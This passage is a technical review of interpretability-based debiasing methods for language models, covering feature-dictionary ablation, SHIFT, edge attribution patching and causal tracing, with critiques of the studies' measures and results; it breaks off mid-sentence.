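In two of the five tasks, the model assigns a race or a gender to a first name. In the other three, it assigns a race, a gender or a level of education to a profession. Each prompt lists eight names or professions, and the model has to give one label after each.

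Shan and Mueller use the name tasks as a control. They want the model to stop linking professions with race or gender, but still identify the group in which a name is more common. If an edit erased demographic information from the model, its accuracy on names would fall. The tasks use 400 names with recorded labels, 50 for each combination of four races and two genders.

For professions, they measure bias with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's answers P and a reference distribution R:

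KL(P‖R) = Σ P(c) · log₂ (P(c) / R(c)),

where the sum runs over the possible labels c. The reference for race and gender is an even split. A profession that the model always labels "male" then scores 1 bit, while one with seven "male" answers and one "female" answer scores 0.456 bits. The maximum for four races is 2 bits. Shan and Mueller average the scores over 41 professions, each of which appears eight times in the prompts for a task.

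The table shows the main results. The selection task is the task used to choose the features, and the bias is always in the answers about professions.

| Selection task | Set removed | Accuracy on names | Bias in bits | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, unedited | | 94.9% | 0.910 | |
| Race from names | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 | −34.2% |
| | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 | +23.6% |
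| | Intersection | 95.1% | 1.784 | +96.0% |
| | Difference | 93.1% | 0.615 | −32.4% |
| Race from professions | Attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 | −23.1% |
| | Correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 | +11.1% |
| | Intersection | 94.6% | 0.911 | +0.1% |
| | Difference | 94.5% | 0.653 | −28.2% |
| Gender, unedited | | 87.3% | 0.686 | |
| Gender from names | Attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 | −6.1% |
| | Correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 | −4.4% |
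| | Intersection | 87.5% | 0.688 | +0.3% |
| | Difference | 88.1% | 0.638 | −7.0% |

For race, attribution is clearly the better rule. Its best edit reduces bias by 34.2% and loses 2.1% of the accuracy on names. Editing with the correlation set from the profession task loses 14.5% of that accuracy and increases bias by 11.1%, although the paper's main text describes this as a minimal improvement. The best-known result for gender is much less impressive, with a 6.1% reduction in bias and a 0.8% gain in accuracy.

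The published change in the gender score may come from about three changed answers. Shan and Mueller report that nearly all professions kept the same score, but that it fell by 0.59 bits for cooks and by 0.54 for both CEOs and supervisors. If a model gives the same label in all eight answers and one of them then switches, the score falls by 0.54 bits. With seven valid answers, it falls by 0.59. These three reductions would lower the average over 41 professions by 0.041 bits, nearly the whole published change of 0.042.

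The reduction for race is spread across more jobs. The scores for sheriffs, engineers, cashiers and developers each fell by about 1 to 1.5 bits, while those for janitors, carpenters and a few other jobs rose slightly.

When Shan and Mueller removed only the intersection, chosen on race and names, the bias nearly doubled, the opposite of what they had hoped. The attribution set consists of the intersection and the difference, yet removing all of it gave almost the same result as removing only the difference. The effects of separate removals are therefore not additive, as with attention heads.

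### Checks on the attribution results

Shan and Mueller also reversed the prompt, so the model had to write each label before the name or profession. With this prompt, removing the features chosen for race reduced accuracy on names and increased race bias. The edit would therefore be hard to rely on in ordinary use, where prompts vary much more.

The attribution edits also made the text less well formed. Perplexity, measured with a separate language model, rose by 30% on average, compared with 4% for the correlation edits. The edit with the best result for race raised perplexity by 3.4%, but one of the gender edits raised it by 70.5%.

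Many of the features with the highest attribution respond to numbers, dates, technical terms or computer code. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model associates formal language with stereotypes about competence. The features might instead help the model follow the prompts' rigid list format, which would explain why removing them often disrupted the formatting.

The Winogender test, which has 720 sentences with ambiguous pronouns, gives better evidence that the edits reduce stereotyping. In 240 of the sentences, the correct answer conflicts with the majority gender of the occupation. The attribution edit raised accuracy on these from 69.6% to 79.6%, about 24 more correct answers, while accuracy on the other 480 hardly changed. But edits to the other three feature sets did almost as well, reaching 78.3% to 78.9% on the same 240 sentences. Two of those edits had slightly increased gender bias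 on the profession prompts, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

Four different feature sets gave nearly the same improvement on Winogender, so the choice of features may not have mattered much there. Removing random features would help test this, but Shan and Mueller do not report such a control. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes one for an image classifier. Suppressing one selected feature at a time lowered the score of the correct class by 0.098 on average, though no single feature was decisive, and suppressing random features barely changed the score. Removing about 2,000 random features at once might have a much larger effect.

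The results are also hard to extend to other models. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, editing features chosen by attribution reduced gender bias by about 24% but race bias by less than 4%. That model could identify race from names only 61.8% of the time, so it had less knowledge to preserve. Shan and Mueller could not repeat the edits on Meta's Llama models, because the available dictionaries gave attribution scores that were zero or too low to use.

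### Prior collapse

For education, the ranking of the two rules reverses. Shan and Mueller compare the model's answers with US labour statistics on the education of people in each profession. Removing attribution features chosen on this task raised the divergence between the two by 75.5%, from 1.692 to 2.969 bits. Removing correlation features lowered it by 30.7%, from 1.692 to 1.172 bits.

After the attribution edit, the model tended to answer "Bachelor" whatever the profession. Shan and Mueller call this prior collapse because the model seems to fall back on a general expectation, or prior, when it loses the information that distinguishes professions.

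| Profession | Unedited | Attribution features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 75% Bachelor, 25% Master | 100% Bachelor |
| Counselor | 25% Bachelor, 75% Master | 86% Bachelor, 14% High school |
| Developer | Mostly Bachelor, 12% Master | 100% Bachelor |

They suggest that the model falls back on the level of education that was most frequent in its training data. On these prompts, however, the unedited model chose a bachelor's degree less often (31.1% of the items) than an associate degree, a shorter qualification (40.5%).

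The correlation edit spread the answers out instead. Its average divergence was lower, but it seems to have made the answers about lawyers less realistic. American lawyers normally need a professional doctorate, and the unedited model always gave lawyers a doctorate. After the edit, only 43% of the answers did, and the rest were split evenly between bachelor's and master's degrees.

Prior collapse may also explain why attribution succeeds on race. The features with high attribution may carry information about the professions themselves. If an edit removes that information, both race and education labels will depend less on the profession, which counts as an improvement for race but as damage for education.

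Two other results fit this explanation. Attribution features chosen for race or gender on the profession tasks increased the education divergence by 19% and 34%. Attribution features chosen for education reduced gender bias by about 10%, more than those chosen for gender did. The name control can't detect this kind of damage, because recognising a name requires no knowledge of professions. Asking where people in each profession usually work would have been a useful additional control.

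### An even split as the fair answer

Because the measure uses an even split as its reference, a model can reduce its measured bias by answering at random. Random answers would still score about 0.32 bits for race on average, because eight answers rarely divide evenly among four labels. The drop from 0.910 to 0.599 bits is therefore about half the drop that random answering would produce. An even split may be a reasonable reference when the prompt gives only a profession, but the measure cannot distinguish a model that has lost a stereotype from one that is confused by the question.

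The measure also combines two kinds of skew. If every profession has the same number of answers, then

average KL = KL of the overall label shares + I(profession; label).

The last term is the mutual information between profession and label. In the unedited model, the four races' overall shares range from 18.6% to 28.0%, and this unevenness contributes only about 0.02 bits. Nearly all of the original 0.910 bits therefore comes from the model linking particular professions to particular races.

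An edit can change this balance. A model that wrote "White" after every profession would get the maximum score of 2 bits, even though its answers would no longer depend on the profession. The intersection edit raised the score to 1.784 bits, which could mean that the model became more stereotyped or that it began to give almost every profession the same label. Reporting the two terms separately would show which happened.

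An even split is also only one possible standard. Suppose seven of every eight nurses are women. If the model labels seven of eight nurses "female", it scores 0.456 bits against an even split and zero against the workforce. The even split treats a profession as no evidence about gender, while the workforce standard treats it as evidence that the model should use accurately. Shan and Mueller use labour statistics for education because professions require different qualifications. Using them for gender and race too would show how much the ranking of the edits depends on the choice of standard, though it would not settle what is fair.

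### SHIFT and human judgement

Neither correlation nor attribution can determine whether a feature is relevant to the task. In SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), Marks and colleagues leave that decision to a person. Attribution first reduces thousands of features to a short list. The person then looks at the texts that activate each listed feature and the tokens it makes more likely, and decides which to ablate.

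SHIFT was tested on a classifier that reads short biographies and decides whether each one describes a professor or a nurse. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the data couldn't show whether the classifier was meant to predict profession or gender. The person using SHIFT supplies that information.

The linear classifier uses the average signal from the second-to-last layer of Pythia-70M. Using integrated gradients, the researchers identified 67 features that strongly affected its error and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the task. For example, they removed a feature that responds to words about women and makes "husband" and "née" more likely, but kept one that responds to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

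The table gives results on balanced data, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The gender column shows how often the answer matches the person's gender if "professor" counts as male and "nurse" as female, so 50% means no dependence on gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of profession and gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
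|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then refitted | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT does better than the concept bottleneck, which limits a classifier to the similarities between a biography and 20 chosen words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". SHIFT also matches the average accuracy of an automatic method that selected 55 features using balanced data with gender labels, and it does considerably better on the worst group. Human judgement was therefore a good way to select features for this small task.

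Dictionary features were more useful than neurons. Marks and colleagues gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons because they could interpret essentially none of them. Even when they used balanced data to help choose neurons, the classifier remained much more dependent on gender than when they used dictionary features.

Refitting the linear classifier on the original skewed data raised its accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as training on balanced data. Refitting is a demanding test because any easily accessible gender information would have been as useful then as it was before. In the biography experiment in *LEACE*, by contrast, refitting undid much of the improvement.

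### Replications and a simpler alternative

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, in place of the person. They scored each feature by multiplying the difference in its average activation between the classes by the effect of one unit of activation on the classifier. *Fairness Pruning* left out the second factor. The product estimates the feature's effect, and is exact for features that feed directly into a linear classifier.

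The model's judgements agreed moderately with human ones, scoring 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures may be somewhat high, since the researchers had adjusted the instructions after comparing the model's ratings with their own. Across dictionaries, the results with and without the model's judgement correlated strongly, at 0.81, so the attribution score seems to determine much of the outcome.

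A single dictionary of a newer type, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, raised accuracy on professions from 59% to 90%. When Karvonen and colleagues used the dictionaries from the original experiment throughout the model, accuracy reached 88%. It reached 86% when they used only those at the embedding, where the model first converts each token into numbers. The embedding result suggested that the classifier's dependence on gender came largely from individual words.

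*SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, examines this possibility. Ablating only the ten features at the embedding gave an accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%. Ablating only the 45 features elsewhere gave 84% and 58.5%. The later features therefore contributed something, but the embedding features, which are the simplest, produced most of the improvement.

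The post also describes a method that needs no dictionary. It deletes gendered pronouns and titles from the biographies, then trains a new classifier on the skewed data. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% on the worst group, which matches SHIFT with refitting. This result came from an early layer of the model, and the layer that Marks and colleagues had used gave only 86.5%. Choosing the layer by its accuracy on balanced data would use information that SHIFT doesn't need, but deleting the words is still a strong baseline because it is much simpler.

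An advantage of SHIFT over deleting words is that the person does not need to suspect a particular cue beforehand, because a list of influential features might reveal an unexpected one. This would be valuable for cues with no obvious associated words, but the biography experiment does not test that case. SHIFT may also have worked so well here because it did almost the same thing as deleting the words.

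The test is less clear on a larger model. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on Gemma-2-2B, it relied mainly on profession, with 86% accuracy on profession and 64% on gender, even though gender fitted the training labels equally well. They therefore reversed the task and removed features related to profession, which raised accuracy on gender to 83%. This tests whether the dictionary separates the two concepts, but the original classifier had much less unwanted bias to remove.

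Another objection, in a discussion titled *Hard DBIC*, concerns the texts that people use to interpret the features. Marks and colleagues took these from a large general collection, which presumably includes male nurses and female professors, so the person judging the features may have learned something from outside the skewed data. One of the experimenters replied that they would expect to interpret the features about as well using only the skewed biographies. Repeating the judgements with only those texts would be an easy way to test this.

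### What feature dictionaries miss

A dictionary describes only part of the model's signal, and the rest is an error term. In the dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained, this error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation. Ablating features leaves the error in place, so any information about gender it contains remains in the model. Removing the error from the main signals between layers severely disrupted the model, so deleting it as well is not a solution.

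Rare concepts are especially likely to end up in a dictionary's error term. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes training specialised dictionaries to recover them. On the biography task, the additional features explained some of the effects that a general dictionary had left in its error term. Training a specialised dictionary requires knowing which subject to specialise in, which removes some of SHIFT's advantage when the unwanted cue is unknown.

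Even when the dictionary represents a concept, a single feature may not capture every instance of it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called feature absorption. A feature for words that start with "S" might respond to 95% of such words and miss the rest, because other features that respond to those words have absorbed the information. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower when only the specific feature is active than when the general one is active too. A feature that seems to mean "female" could similarly miss some names, and ablating it would leave the model's response to those names unchanged.

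They tested more than 200 dictionaries, partly with a benchmark derived from SHIFT. Larger dictionaries reconstructed signals better but usually did worse at removing an unwanted cue, even when more features could be ablated. This is probably because a large dictionary splits a concept into many narrow features, and some are easy to miss. Dictionaries designed to learn broad and narrow features together generally improved with size. Simpler methods without dictionaries still did better on several of the benchmark's tasks. Researchers continue to use the SHIFT-based test to compare training methods, as in *Aligned Training* (2026).

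The features also depend partly on chance. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several dictionaries on the same layer of an image model, changing only the random starting values. Li paired each feature with the most similar one in another dictionary, ablated the two separately, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was no more than half the size of the original change.

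Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. None passed when Li shuffled the pairs, so the agreement was not due to chance. But many features that looked similar had different effects, often because they were active on different parts of an image. If an edit relies on a few features from one dictionary, repeating the whole selection with another dictionary would show how much the result depends on the choice of dictionary.

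## Cutting edges between the components of language models

An attention head may serve several purposes partly because many later components use its output. An edit can change that output for only one of these components, while the others still receive the original signal. In principle, this is more selective than changing the output for all of them.

In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total for each token, and later components read from that total. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore treat a component's input as the sum of the outputs of all the components before it. An edge is one term in such a sum. If a feed-forward block receives

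input = z₁ + z₂ + z₃,

the edge from the second component to this block is z₂ in this sum. Cutting the edge changes z₂ here but leaves it alone in every other sum.

An edge of this kind has no weight of its own to set to zero, so researchers usually use activation patching. They run the model on the original ("clean") prompt and replace z₂, only in the input to the component that the edge leads to, with its value from a matched "corrupted" prompt. This edit needs a corrupted version of every text the model processes, which would be awkward in ordinary use.

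Language models also have far more edges than components. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks, but 32,491 edges if the query, key and value of each head count as separate inputs, or 11,611 if each head has one input. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) count 11,600 edges in GPT-2 and report that ablating 12 of them reduced toxic text with minimal loss on other inputs.

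Finding such edges by trial takes a lot of compute, because each test needs a separate run of the model for each prompt. Testing 32,491 edges on 660 prompts would take about 21 million runs. *AtP* (2024) notes that in the largest models, even the nodes may number in the billions.

### Estimating the effect of every edge at once

Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all these effects from gradients. Let L be the quantity of interest, such as a bias score, and let x be the clean input of component v. Patching the edge from component u changes x by

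δ = z′ᵤ − zᵤ,

where zᵤ is u's output on the clean prompt and z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted one. A Taylor expansion gives the new value of L:

L(x + δ) = L(x) + δ · ∇L(x) + ½ δᵀHδ + …

The gradient ∇L(x) contains the slope of L with respect to each number in v's input, and the matrix H describes how these slopes change. Edge attribution patching keeps only the term with the gradient:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇L(x).

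For example, if the difference between the two outputs is (−1, 0.5) and the gradient is (0.4, 0.2), the score is −0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3. The method predicts that patching this edge will lower L by 0.3.

The method is fast because v's input is a sum. Changing any term by δ changes the sum by δ, so all the edges into v share the same gradient. One backward pass gives the gradients for every component, and two forward passes give the outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. For 660 prompts, the method needs fewer than 2,000 passes instead of 21 million.

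### When the estimate is wrong

The estimate is exact only if L changes linearly between the clean and corrupted values. Suppose L equals x up to a limit of 1 and stays at 1 for any larger x. If the clean value is 2 and the corrupted value is 0, patching lowers L from 1 to 0, but the score is zero because the slope at x = 2 is zero.

Integrated gradients, the technique that Voria and colleagues applied to neurons, reduces this problem by averaging the slope along the path. At the five points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. Multiplying this average by the change of −2 gives −0.8, much closer to the true −1. Hanna and colleagues apply this idea to edges by running the model on five blends of the two prompts, so the gradients take about five times as long to compute.

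They tested both versions on GPT-2 Small by keeping only the selected edges, patching all the others, and checking whether the model behaved as before. For subject–verb agreement, the plain version failed completely with fewer than 1,000 edges, while integrated gradients worked much better. On prompts such as "The nurse said that", where the model tends to continue with a stereotyped pronoun, the two did about equally well. Integrated gradients often found better sets of edges, but it did not consistently estimate the effects of individual edges more accurately.

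The errors can be large. In a small model that completes documentation for computer code, Syed and colleagues found that the scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects of patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) covers heads and neurons in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the full range of true effects. One head in GPT-2 had the seventh largest true effect, but the estimate ranked it 27th.

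Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to curvature in the network after the patched component. Computing the next term of the expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, moved the head from 27th to 12th place. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) instead measures a few effects exactly and uses them to correct the rest. In its GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the error. Someone planning to cut a few hundred edges could also patch each one separately first. This would reveal edges with overestimated effects but would not find important edges that the estimate had missed.

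### Positive words after "we" and "they"

*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) used edge attribution patching to study whether GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B write more positively about "us" than about "them".

The 660 prompts combine 165 identities, from nurses to Yankees fans, with four sentence patterns. One prompt tells the model to consider itself "liberals" and continues "We are so". Each prompt has two corrupted versions. In this example, one replaces "liberals" with the meaningless word "abc", and the other replaces "We" with "They".

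To measure sentiment, they use a list of 10,219 words that people have rated for happiness from 1 to 9. Words above 6 count as positive and words below 4 as negative. The score is

average of (P₊ − P₋),

where P₊ and P₋ are the total probabilities of positive and negative words among the model's most likely next tokens. If positive words have a total probability of 0.4 and negative words 0.1, the score is 0.3.

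Prama and colleagues also generated 30-token continuations for 75 pairs of prompts per model. The average sentiment was 0.22 to 0.23 after "we" and 0.12 to 0.17 after "they", and the difference was statistically significant in all four models. The next-token scores are harder to interpret because, in every model, the published score is higher for "they" prompts than for "we" prompts (0.293 against 0.277 in GPT-2 Small). By the paper's definition, this would mean that "they" gets the more positive continuations, which the paper does not explain.

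The choice of corrupted prompt is another difficulty. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that different corrupted prompts for the same task can lead to systematically different sets of components. Prama and colleagues selected edges mainly with the "abc" version, because a small set of edges reproduced the score better with that version. But it changes the identity and keeps the pronoun, so the selected edges are those through which an identity affects positive wording. They may not be the edges that distinguish "we" from "they". The version that swaps the pronoun would have been a more direct test.

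### Patching selected and random edges

Prama and colleagues then patched the highest-scoring 1% of edges, about 325 in GPT-2 Small and over 5,000 in each Llama model. As a control, they patched the same number of randomly chosen edges. They measured the damage with CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical; HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text; and perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

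| Model | Edges patched | Bias score | CoLA | HellaSwag | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Selected | −3.24% | −9.26% | −7.00% | Hundreds |
| | Random | −1.62% | −12.96% | −5.45% | Over a million |
| GPT-2 Large | Selected | −14.76% | −12.28% | −23.68% | Thousands |
| | Random | −5.69% | −15.79% | −28.95% | Over a million |
| Llama-2 7B | Selected | −26.41% | −18.18% | −64.23% | Thousands |
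| | Random | −6.27% | −16.36% | −65.57% | Thousands |
| Llama-3 8B | Selected | −35.60% | −20.69% | −53.98% | About 100,000 |
| | Random | −9.88% | −18.97% | −50.44% | About 300,000 |

This section gives perplexities only as orders of magnitude because some of the published figures look unreliable. For example, the published increases for edits of 5% of edges in three different models all end in 092.63.

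Even so, the damage is severe. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,257. Patching random edges raised the perplexity of both GPT-2 models far above that. HellaSwag offers four options per question, so a model that fell from 75% to guessing, at 25%, would lose two thirds of its accuracy. The Llama models lost more than half of theirs.

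Cutting the selected edges reduced the bias score two to four times as much as cutting the random ones. The losses on CoLA and HellaSwag were similar, and perplexity rose less with the selected edges, so general damage can't explain the whole reduction in bias. The control is also fairly demanding, because Prama and colleagues drew the random edges from highly active ones, and cutting those probably does more damage than cutting typical edges.

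But the ranking selects edges for their effect on this score, so a larger change from patching them is to be expected. As with Jahan's pronoun gap, the score would also fall if positive and negative words became less likely in the same proportion. Prama and colleagues do not report repeating the 30-token test after patching, which would have shown whether the gap between "we" and "they" had narrowed. They present the patching as a way to study the model, not as a usable method of removing bias.

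Smaller edits would have been more informative. In the Llama models, patching 10% of the edges reduced bias by about the same amount as patching 1%, so most of the benefit may come from far fewer than 5,000 edges. *Circuit Breaking* cut only 12 edges, which suggests that much smaller edits are worth trying. Measuring bias and general ability across a range of edit sizes, from ten edges upwards, would show whether bias falls before general ability does.

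### Attribution score and behaviour

Prama and colleagues also calculated the top edges' share of the total attribution score. This measure makes the bias look much more concentrated than the patching results do.

| Model | Top edges | Share of attribution score | Fall in bias score after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 5% | At least 90% | 5.66% |
| GPT-2 Large | 5% | About 90% or more | 15.04% |
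| Llama-2 7B | 1% | About 70% | 26.41% |
| Llama-3 8B | 5% | At least 90% | 35.48% |

They conclude from the shares in the last column that a small fraction of edges accounts for most of the biased behaviour, but a large share shows only that a few estimated effects are much larger than the rest.

The two measures can differ for several reasons. The scores are absolute values, like those in *Fairness Pruning*, so edges that raise the bias and edges that lower it both add to the total, but patching them together partly cancels their effects. The effects may also overlap, or the gradient may overestimate them.

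In another test, they kept only the top 30 edges and ablated the rest. For "we" prompts, the resulting score differed from the full model's by 0.168 in GPT-2 Small (61% of the original 0.277) and by 0.214 in GPT-2 Large (86% of the original 0.250), so 30 edges are far from enough to reproduce the behaviour.

### Nationality and gender

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) had earlier used the same method on GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. Their prompts about nationality have the form "Afghan people are so", with or without "As expected" at the start. Their prompts about gender describe someone, such as a doctor, who makes a mistake or performs a miracle. The bias score is the total probability of positive words, or of words associated with men, among the ten most likely next tokens. The corrupted prompts used "Emirati" and "broadcaster", which had produced little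 bias.

They patched the top 400 edges in GPT-2 Small (about 1.2% of all edges), the top 1,000 in GPT-2 Large (about 0.1%) and the top 3,000 in Llama-2 (about 0.2%). Each entry below gives the percentage change in bias, in performance on CoLA and in performance on a test of recognising names in text, in that order.

| Prompts | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | −35.9 / −22.6 / −20.4 | +8.9 / −3.1 / −6.0 | −9.2 / −2.1 / 0.0 |
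| Nationality, with "As expected" | −30.4 / −18.1 / −12.6 | −71.3 / −4.7 / −3.4 | −35.4 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Profession, mistake | −21.9 / −0.7 / −2.7 | −2.9 / −6.4 / −0.2 | −28.8 / −5.7 / −6.3 |
| Profession, miracle | −19.9 / −2.6 / −2.8 | −1.2 / −10.0 / −1.2 | −25.0 / −7.1 / −3.9 |

Some of these edits look much better than those of Prama and colleagues. In Llama-2, one edit reduced nationality bias by 35.4% with practically no loss on either language test. Chandna and colleagues patched a smaller share of the edges and used real words in the corrupted bias prompts, which may have disrupted the model less. However, they did not measure perplexity, where Prama and colleagues found the worst damage.

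The results also vary with the wording of the prompts. In GPT-2 Large, the edit raised bias by 8.9% on the plain prompts and lowered it by 71.3% when the prompts began with "As expected". The top edges for the two wordings hardly overlap, although the sentences mean almost the same thing. An edit based on one wording may therefore not work on another.

These edits were not compared with cutting randomly chosen edges, so it is unclear how much the choice of edges contributed. The bias score counts only words associated with men, so it would fall if the model switched to neutral words, even if words associated with women became no more likely.

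The losses on the language tests may also partly depend on the corrupted inputs. For these tests, Chandna and colleagues corrupted sentences by replacing every noun with "XYZ" or swapping two random words. The patched edges therefore carry signals from a corrupted sentence while the model judges the grammar of the original. Replacing each signal with its average over many texts would avoid this, and Hanna and colleagues consider that a reasonable alternative to patching.

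### Different edges after fine-tuning

Both studies selected edges again after training the models further on other texts. Prama and colleagues compared the top 300 edges before and after fine-tuning on the works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to their prompts. About 90% of the edges stayed the same in GPT-2 Small and about half in Llama-3, but only 10% did for "they" prompts in GPT-2 Large and only 2% for "we" prompts in Llama-2.

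Fine-tuning meant to reduce the difference between "we" and "they" also had mixed effects. GPT-2 Small kept 98% of its top edges. Llama-3 kept none of its top edges for "we" prompts, but 84% of the edges selected using "we" and "they" prompts together.

Chandna and colleagues found that fine-tuning noticeably changed the list of top edges in all three of their models, even though fine-tuning on Shakespeare left the bias unchanged. A developer who fine-tunes a model would therefore have to select the edges again, because an old list might miss much of the bias.

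Edges may change more easily than nodes. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on mathematical tasks changed the selected edges two to three times as much as the selected nodes.

Some of the apparent change may come from the selection method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that importance scores vary from one input to another even when researchers measure the effects exactly. A cut-off magnifies small differences, because an edge that slips from 300th to 301st place drops off the list. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the type of ablation, the size threshold and other analysis choices, using options from published studies. For one model and one task, the instability of the selected edges was 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random sets of the same size.

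A cut-off alone can't explain an overlap of 0% or 2%, since even the highest-ranked edges must have changed rank. The intermediate figures would be easier to interpret alongside a comparison of lists from the same model and different prompts, but neither study of bias reports one.

### Whether the selected edges belong to one behaviour

Chandna and colleagues found little overlap between the top edges for nationality and gender, and concluded that models represent these biases separately. But low overlap between sets of edges is common. Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2 Small's edges for different tasks and often found a Jaccard index of only 0.05 to 0.15, while the nodes overlapped more. They also found that one task's edges could work well for a second task even when the second task's edges did not work well for the first, so a moderate overlap is weak evidence of whether two tasks share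 a mechanism.

A better test is to disable the components selected for one task and measure the damage to performance on other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) did this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models. They selected nodes instead of edges, so their results apply only indirectly to cutting edges.

For each example, they selected the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution scores, calculated with integrated gradients. A task's circuit consisted of the nodes selected for at least half of its examples. They then measured consistency, the share of a typical example's selected nodes that belong to the task's circuit, and specificity, the extra accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit instead of another task's.

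| Nodes | Consistency (median) | Specificity (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual feed-forward neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Attention heads and feed-forward blocks recurred across examples, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Individual neurons were much more specific, but few recurred. In a preliminary test on one model, dictionary features gave results similar to neurons.

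A circuit can also depend more on the attribution method than on the task. For the same task, circuits of heads and blocks from two different methods had a Jaccard index of only 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56 when both came from integrated gradients.

The edges in the two studies of bias connect heads and whole feed-forward blocks, so they probably have a similar problem. The top three edges that Prama and colleagues list for each model all start at feed-forward blocks. Li and Subramani found that all six tasks shared 17 components in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of which were feed-forward blocks. The top edge that Chandna and colleagues found for gender in GPT-2 Small runs from the input to the first feed-forward block. Hanna and colleagues found that this edge is often crucial for other tasks too.

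It is therefore unsurprising that patching these edges damages other abilities. Both studies rank edges only by their effect on bias, without protecting edges that the model needs for other work. Venkatesh and colleagues divided bias flow by accuracy flow for this reason, and Zayed and colleagues protected the heads that mattered most for perplexity. Edges could be protected with little extra compute by calculating a second attribution score on ordinary text and excluding edges that score highly on both. A stricter control than patching random edges would be to patch edges selected for an unrelated task, which also matter to the model but have no particular connection to the bias.

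## Whether finding information shows where to edit, and whether the edit lasts

A method that ranks edges, heads or neurons is useful only if the ranking predicts what an edit will do. In the small classifiers, information flow predicted the effect of single cuts only moderately well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) raised a more serious doubt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which studied changing individual facts in language models. They found that knowing where a model appears to store a fact hardly helps to choose the best layer for changing it. Later experiments have complicated that result, partly because they also tested how well edits last.

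### Causal tracing and the edit it guided

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. It starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter then runs the noisy prompt again, but restores the original signal at one token in a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

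(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy).

If the restored signal raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5.

Meng and colleagues, who introduced the technique in 2022, traced the recall of facts to the feed-forward blocks of early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. They designed an editing method called ROME to act there. It treats a block's output matrix W as a memory. A key k, which represents the subject, goes in, and a value v = Wk, which contains the associated fact, comes out. To store a new value v*, ROME adds a matrix Δ to W. The simplest choice is

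Δ = (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying Δ by k gives v* − Wk, the required change. Multiplying Δ by any key perpendicular to k gives zero, so that key keeps its old value. ROME refines this update with statistics about other subjects.

### Tracing effect and edit success

Hase and colleagues tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, on 652 facts that it completes correctly. ROME edits layer 6 of this model by default, but for many of the facts the tracing effect was largest in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

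If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work better at layers where the fact has a large tracing effect. Hase and colleagues edited every fact at nine different layers, each time replacing the true answer with a false one. Their measure of success was

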